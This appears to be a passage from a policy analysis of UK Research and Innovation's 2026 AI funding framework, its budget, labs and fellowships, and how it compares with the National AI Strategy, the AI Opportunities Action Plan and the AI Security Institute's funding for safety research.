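But outsiders can't easily see what has changed. According to *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* (2025), an analysis by the research advocacy group Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), it is "not possible to compare these allocations with previous years". UKRI's explanation is that it organised the budget around outcomes, which it called the most significant change to its funding model since its creation, so the new budget lines do not match the old ones.

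This is a fair reason for not placing the two sets of tables side by side, but a weaker one for giving no estimate at all, since UKRI put a total on its existing AI portfolio in 2021. Without an estimate, nobody outside UKRI can check how much of the "record" £1.6 billion is an increase and how much is existing spending under a new heading.

CaSE also found no clear explanation of how UKRI had decided each sector's share. It calculated that AI's share would rise from 15% to 32% while the share for life sciences fell from 31% to 19%. CaSE described these as shares of the whole budget for government priorities, but the AI percentages fit only the part reserved for industrial sectors. AI's share of that whole budget rises from about 7% to 18%.

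Paul Howarth, president-elect of the Institute of Physics, told Times Higher Education that the plans would create uncertainty, and warned against hasty cuts to early-stage research. UKRI has promised to protect curiosity-driven work, which gets £3.65 billion in 2026 to 2027. By November 2026, the new model and related decisions had led to what Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) calls "enormous blowback" on matters from research culture to radio telescopes.

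### What UKRI has delivered so far

In February, UKRI promised to publish a delivery plan for the AI framework "shortly", but it does not appear to have published a separate one by early December. The closest equivalent is a short passage in the organisation-wide plan that UKRI (2026) published in July, alongside a new corporate strategy. The passage names activities for each of the six areas but gives few sums or dates. *Our strategy and delivery plan* says that UKRI will report on the wider plan in its annual report to Parliament.

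The plan's clearest AI target is for at least 90% of UKRI-funded doctoral students to have access to relevant AI training. UKRI did not say what share has access now. A university could meet the target by offering every student an online course, even if few finished it. UKRI also plans at least four new national supercomputing services and more training in AI hardware and chip design.

#### The Fundamental AI Research Labs

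The first major investment under the framework was in new AI labs. EPSRC originally invited bids for a single lab. It offered to pay 80% of the cost of an 18-month research project worth up to £7.5 million, plus up to £1.9 million for doctoral training, according to *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge. If the lab passed a review, known as a stage gate, it would run for six years and receive up to £32 million more, bringing the total to up to about £40 million.

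In June 2026 EPSRC chose two labs instead of one and raised the total funding to as much as £60 million. UKRI presented this as going further than planned. The programme did grow, but the average for each lab is at most £30 million, a quarter less than EPSRC had intended for a single lab. Each lab starts with around £8 million, and the remaining funding, up to about £44 million, depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026.

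University College London (UCL) leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. The lab's researchers will look for alternatives to the few model designs behind most current AI, and build open-source systems that can run on widely available hardware. Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, with UCL and Imperial College London. BOLD will work on new learning algorithms, AI that cooperates with people, and robots.

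Both labs fit the framework's interest in AI that needs less computing power. UKRI does not describe safety as a main research subject of either lab, although Foerster, who leads BOLD, wants AI that is "better aligned with human needs". EPSRC spreads the scientific risk by backing two labs with different approaches, but Oxford and UCL belong to both.

#### Fellowships and smaller grants

On 16 November 2026 UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows with more than £39 million in funding, or about £2 million each. Three hold Global Fellowships, which bring leading AI researchers to the UK. The other 17 hold Pioneer Fellowships, which help experts in other disciplines to use AI. Neil Cummins, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, will use AI to study more than a million handwritten wills. Jocelyn Monroe, a physicist at Oxford, will use the search for dark matter to develop more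 trustworthy systems for detecting extremely rare events.

Another call, which closed on 1 December, supports early attempts to use AI in science and engineering. UKRI offered £5 million in total for projects costing up to £250,000 each and lasting up to a year. If UKRI pays its usual 80% of costs, the money would cover about 25 projects of the maximum size. UKRI opened the call before giving the spending final approval.

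The labs, fellowships and this call come to at most £104 million, about 7% of the four-year AI budget. Some of the rest probably goes to programmes that began before the framework. UKRI has said that each priority programme's plans will depend partly on its existing commitments.

### Pressure on the later years

The AI budget may be cut. In October 2026 the government made a second 1% cut to departments' capital budgets, which include research funding. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimated that the two cuts would leave the department that funds UKRI with around £1 billion less by 2030. The department had not decided what to cut, but UKRI receives the largest share of its capital spending. About 85% of the AI money is due in the three years when both cuts apply.

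UKRI must also direct £1 billion of its existing funding towards "big bets" in leading regional clusters. Coe expects this money to come from the budgets for government priorities and companies, which include all £1.6 billion for AI. AI could still benefit, because he expects UKRI to adapt its priority programmes to support these clusters, but the government has not yet defined which clusters qualify.

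## How the priorities compare with national AI policy

UKRI's February 2021 review came about seven months before the government's National AI Strategy, and UKRI's 2026 framework came 13 months after the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Both government plans assigned work to UKRI, but they also covered matters outside its control, such as regulation, visas and the use of AI in public services.

### The National AI Strategy of September 2021

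The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) built its ten-year strategy on three pillars: investing in the long-term needs of AI, spreading its benefits to every sector and region, and governing it in a way that encourages innovation and protects the public.

UKRI's main task came under the investment pillar. It was to launch a National AI Research and Innovation Programme that would "align" funding across its research councils and Innovate UK. DCMS described AI research in the UK as "rich but siloed", and gave the programme five aims:

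- develop new AI technologies, including responsible and trustworthy ones
- support adventurous, high-risk ideas and pay to develop the most promising further
- train and keep leading researchers and specialists such as software engineers
- connect researchers around the country, with The Alan Turing Institute as the hub
- help companies and public bodies adopt AI, partly through research on challenges such as health and net zero

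UKRI also had to work with the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit, on a study of how much computing power the UK needed for AI and a programme for sectors that could gain from AI but had been slow to use it.

### Evidence of influence in both directions

In January 2021 the AI Council (2021) told ministers to build on the suggestions in UKRI's forthcoming review. After publishing the review, UKRI was in talks with the Office for AI while the government prepared its strategy. The review and the strategy both called for "next generation" AI and contrasted the UK's strong research with its weaker record of using the results. In the strategy, DCMS wanted to maximise the "creativity and adventure" of researchers, which is nearly word for word what UKRI had written. DCMS also linked to an interim UKRI review of its AI grants when it explained why companies struggle to turn AI projects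 into products.

This is good evidence that UKRI influenced the strategy, but it does not show who drafted the passages on research. Some of the ideas also had other sources. The AI Council, for example, had asked for a stronger Turing Institute. KeyFacts Energy's *UKRI welcomes government’s national AI strategy* (2021) reports that on the day the strategy came out, Lynn Gladden, then EPSRC's executive chair, said UKRI was already working with partners to establish the national programme. UKRI had therefore probably helped to plan the programme.

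The strategy in turn seems to have shaped what EPSRC funded. DCMS listed low-power and sustainable AI, difficult datasets, interaction between people and AI, reasoning, and mathematical theory as subjects for basic research. A year later EPSRC opened one call for hubs on mathematical foundations and another that included real-world data. It also funded projects on health and net zero, the two challenges DCMS had given as examples. The eleven areas of the 2021 review were much broader. However, UKRI may have supplied the list of subjects to DCMS, so the influence could have gone both ways.

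### What became of the national programme

DCMS put the programme among its long-term actions, for "the next 12 months and beyond". In slides, Rodden, then the department's chief scientific adviser, promised an action plan that would include "the level of investment in AI". The plan DCMS published in July 2022 gave sums for individual schemes but no overall figure for future investment. It did not name the national programme, although it referred to "new research hubs" that the Turing would connect. DCMS promised to update the plan every year. By the time the first update was due, the government had moved AI policy to the new DSIT.

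UKRI delivered most of the programme's parts, including hubs, fellowships and doctoral centres, but as separate schemes led mainly by EPSRC. The regional and national networks, which the University of Birmingham called one of the "most anticipated investments" in the strategy, became self-governing hubs with no duty to work with the Turing. The reason for having a single national programme was to align funding across UKRI, but UKRI only began to replace its councils' separate AI schemes with one priority programme in 2026.

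The joint tasks had more modest results. With UKRI's support, the Turing led a review of researchers' computing needs that fed into a wider government review of computing. On business adoption, DCMS reported in 2022 that Innovate UK would have £35 million for AI companies and their customers. Innovate UK's later BridgeAI programme, which helps firms in sectors with little experience of AI, appears to continue this work.

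### The Action Plan of January 2025

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for UK ministers soon after Labour came to power. The plan has 50 recommendations. In a response published the same day, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the government agreed with 47 of them and partly agreed with two. On the remaining one, about copyright, it pointed to a consultation.

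Most of the work in Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The plan gave UKRI few tasks by name, but the government included UKRI in three of its replies to the recommendations, on scholarships, fellowships and the Alan Turing Institute. Other recommendations fell to UKRI because it funds the universities, computers or business schemes involved.

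Clifford asked for 15 new Turing AI Pioneer Fellowships and 25 more fellowships for people already working in AI. The government agreed to expand the scheme by autumn 2026. UKRI's November 2026 awards included 17 Pioneer Fellowships but only three Global Fellowships. Together, these make up half of the 40 he asked for. UKRI still has some time to award more, because he spread the other 25 over three years.

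Clifford proposed a scholarship as prestigious as the Rhodes, starting with 100 undergraduate and master's students. DSIT was to work out with UKRI which level of study suited it best. The result was the Spärck AI scholarship, for hundreds of master's students at nine universities. The government set up a separate scheme for undergraduates.

**Data.** Clifford suggested that universities should get more credit for creating valuable datasets. The credit would come through the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps decide each university's funding. He wanted the planned National Data Library, which will open up public-sector data, to discuss this with UKRI. The government agreed, but a year later it had reported no change to the assessment.

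The government promised to work with UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute to "drive progress at the cutting edge", and to give an update in autumn 2025. Its January 2026 progress report did not mention the institute. Three months later, UKRI's review panel proposed a security and defence mission for the institute, which is narrower than the role Clifford envisaged.

**Business adoption.** At the 2025 autumn budget, the government announced that it would expand BridgeAI across priority sectors. It expects the programme to help thousands of businesses before the end of this Parliament.

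The progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), gave an overall score of 38 out of 50. The score counts the government's own commitments, which were often weaker than Clifford's recommendations. For example, he asked for a new process to speed up procurement, and DSIT agreed to "scope and understand options", which a department can do without changing how it buys anything.

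In *AI report card update* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin called the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus" and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, called the official reaction to the anniversary a "predictable flurry of reassurance".

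### Where the four documents differ

| | 2021 review (UKRI) | National AI Strategy (2021) | Action Plan (2025) | 2026 framework (UKRI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Discovery-led work on next-generation and responsible AI, plus applications | One national programme across UKRI, from theory to use | Keep frontier AI research in the UK and build on AI for science and robotics | Lead in five technical fields and invest in the underlying disciplines |
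| Skills | Recruit, train and keep people with broad skills | Fellowships, PhDs, conversion courses and new visas | Train tens of thousands of AI professionals by 2030 and headhunt top researchers | Expand doctoral and fellowship schemes designed with industry |
| Computing and data | Stop access from being a barrier | Study computing needs and improve access to data | Expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030 and open at least five public datasets | Build up the AIRR and make data reusable |
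| Business adoption | Help firms develop and deploy AI | Joint programme for sectors slow to use AI | Use government purchasing and sector champions to spread AI | Support AI companies that could grow and fund places to test systems |
| Safety | Responsible and trustworthy AI | Trustworthy AI through UKRI, and work on catastrophic risks by the government | Expand AISI and invest in ways to test AI products | Safety as one of four kinds of technical research on responsible AI |

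The documents agree most on skills. In 2021, DCMS wanted more data scientists and software engineers in research, and in 2026 UKRI promised them recognised career frameworks. On computing, the government first studied the problem and later set a numerical target.

Economic growth was already an aim in 2021, when DCMS wanted the UK to have "the highest amount of economic and productivity growth due to AI", and it later became a higher priority. The larger change was that the government became more willing to support individual companies. Clifford argued that private investors would not fund a British challenger to the leading AI companies, and that the country needed "national champions". His models were the government agencies that directed industry in Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. The government responded by setting up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI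 companies. UKRI also shifted towards supporting companies, setting aside more than a quarter of its £1.6 billion AI budget to help them.

The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, saw a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". This fairly describes the plan as a whole, although Clifford also wanted more money for safety research.

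Public engagement became less of a priority after 2021. That year, UKRI made it one of the eleven areas and wanted researchers to draw on "public opinions and perceptions" when they designed AI. DCMS gave the leaders of the national programme a smaller task, to engage with the public and "inspire" future researchers. None of Clifford's 50 recommendations is mainly about public engagement, and it is not one of the six areas of UKRI's 2026 framework. Clifford discussed public trust largely as something that would help people adopt AI, which is different from asking the public what AI should do. *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, from the University of Cambridge's AI programme, ai@cam, argued that AI policy was not meeting social needs as it should, and asked the government to connect policy to "public interests and concerns".

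UKRI's five technical fields do not come from the Action Plan. Clifford expected agentic systems to arrive "very soon" and wanted data centres to be sustainable, but he did not treat either as a field for university research. He showed no particular interest in explainable AI, human-in-the-loop systems or edge computing. The closest matches date from 2021, four years earlier, when the AI Council suggested explainable AI as a subject for an ambitious research programme and DCMS listed sustainable AI and human-AI interaction. So at least three of the "bold choices" of 2026 had already appeared in national policy documents. This makes them less novel than UKRI suggested, but it also means UKRI is building on subjects it has supported for some time.

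### DSIT's plans for science and computing

DSIT published two more detailed plans between the Action Plan and UKRI's framework: the Compute Roadmap in July 2025 and the AI for Science Strategy in November.

The roadmap, which DSIT had promised for spring, was its response to Clifford's call for a long-term computing plan. Under it, UKRI mainly pays for machines and helps deliver them. UKRI's budget includes the national supercomputing service in Edinburgh, and the UK government said UKRI would deliver the upgrade of Cambridge's Dawn through the 2026 framework. The upgrade should give Cambridge six times its previous capacity.

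Public AI computing grew from 2 to 21 exaFLOPS between 2024 and 2025, according to an infographic on the plan's first year, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. The growth came largely from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in July 2025. The target for 2030 is 420 exaFLOPS, exactly 20 times the 2025 figure. The baseline for the promised expansion therefore seems to include Isambard-AI, and nearly all of that expansion is still to come.

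The cost of computing is less clear. In the progress report, the prime minister put it at £2 billion. Two months earlier, the UK government had given the same figure for the whole Action Plan, including spending on AI in science. If both figures refer to the same money, less than £2 billion is left for computing.

The AI for Science Strategy concentrates on engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. It again leaves out agriculture and the creative industries, which UKRI listed as fields of application in 2021.

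DSIT's most demanding request is that, by 2030, UKRI's own laboratories and facilities should store and curate all "relevant and useful" data from every experiment, in a form that other researchers can find and reuse. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, another of UKRI's councils, will start by improving the infrastructure at Harwell, including at Diamond Light Source, which produces intense X-rays for research. This could give AI researchers much more data. But someone has to decide which data are relevant and useful, and a lenient reading would make the target easy to meet.

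UKRI and DSIT also run the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how research works. It has funded 18 early-career fellows to examine how AI is changing science, including in peer review, and will survey researchers across the country about their use of AI. DSIT gave some of the strategy's more adventurous work to other bodies. For example, the Sovereign AI Unit will run the call for autonomous laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out.

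### Who pays for AI safety research

The government separated research on the most extreme risks from UKRI's work as early as 2021. In the National AI Strategy, DCMS took seriously the possibility of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, and planned for the government to work with defence and national security bodies and leading researchers on how to "mitigate catastrophic risks". UKRI's programme was meant to make AI more trustworthy, more transparent and easier to adopt.

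Since 2023 the main public body for these risks has been the AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026 to 2030, or £240 million in total, which is about 15% of UKRI's AI budget for the same period. AISI's funding would be about a quarter of UKRI's AI budget in the first year but about a ninth in the last, because AISI's funding is flat while UKRI's more than doubles.

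Clifford had asked the government to "support and grow" AISI. In January 2026 the government said the £240 million would expand AISI's work, but DSIT's figures show a fall from £66 million in 2025 to 2026, and DSIT states in a footnote that the money is "to maintain current operations". AISI's funding grew only with the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026. If AISI receives all of it by 2030, its total will be £360 million, or about 23% of UKRI's AI budget.

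AISI spends much of its money on employing its own researchers, while UKRI mostly funds universities and companies. By January 2026, AISI had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 advanced models.

UKRI and AISI work together on two grant schemes, both led by AISI. AISI launched its Systemic AI Safety grants in October 2024 with EPSRC and Innovate UK, offering up to £200,000 a project for research on the risks AI poses to society and its infrastructure. UKRI is also a partner in AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, which began in July 2025 with £15 million.

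Clifford made the main case for a specialist institute, pointing out that AISI was the first body of its kind to test advanced models before their release. He argued that any new regulation should preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" it had built up. Companies are unlikely to give the same access to every university group with a grant. AISI can also recruit directly from the companies. Its technical staff include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, few of whom would have joined through an ordinary research council competition.

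One argument for a larger UKRI role is that the AI Council wanted the UK in 2021 to stay at the forefront of AI while "integrating approaches to ethics, security and social impacts". DCMS applied a similar principle when it put trustworthiness and next-generation AI in the same research programme. UKRI can now fund a new kind of AI system without funding research on how to control it, because that is AISI's subject. The trust that Clifford valued also has a drawback, because AISI depends on companies' goodwill to see their unreleased models. It is therefore useful to have another funder that can support critical research without risking that access.

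Both arguments have merit, and it would be fairly natural for AISI to test the newest models while UKRI funds slower, more independent work in universities. The joint grants are a small step in this direction. But without a figure for safety in UKRI's AI budget, it is impossible to tell whether these grants supplement a larger UKRI safety effort or make up most of its safety funding.
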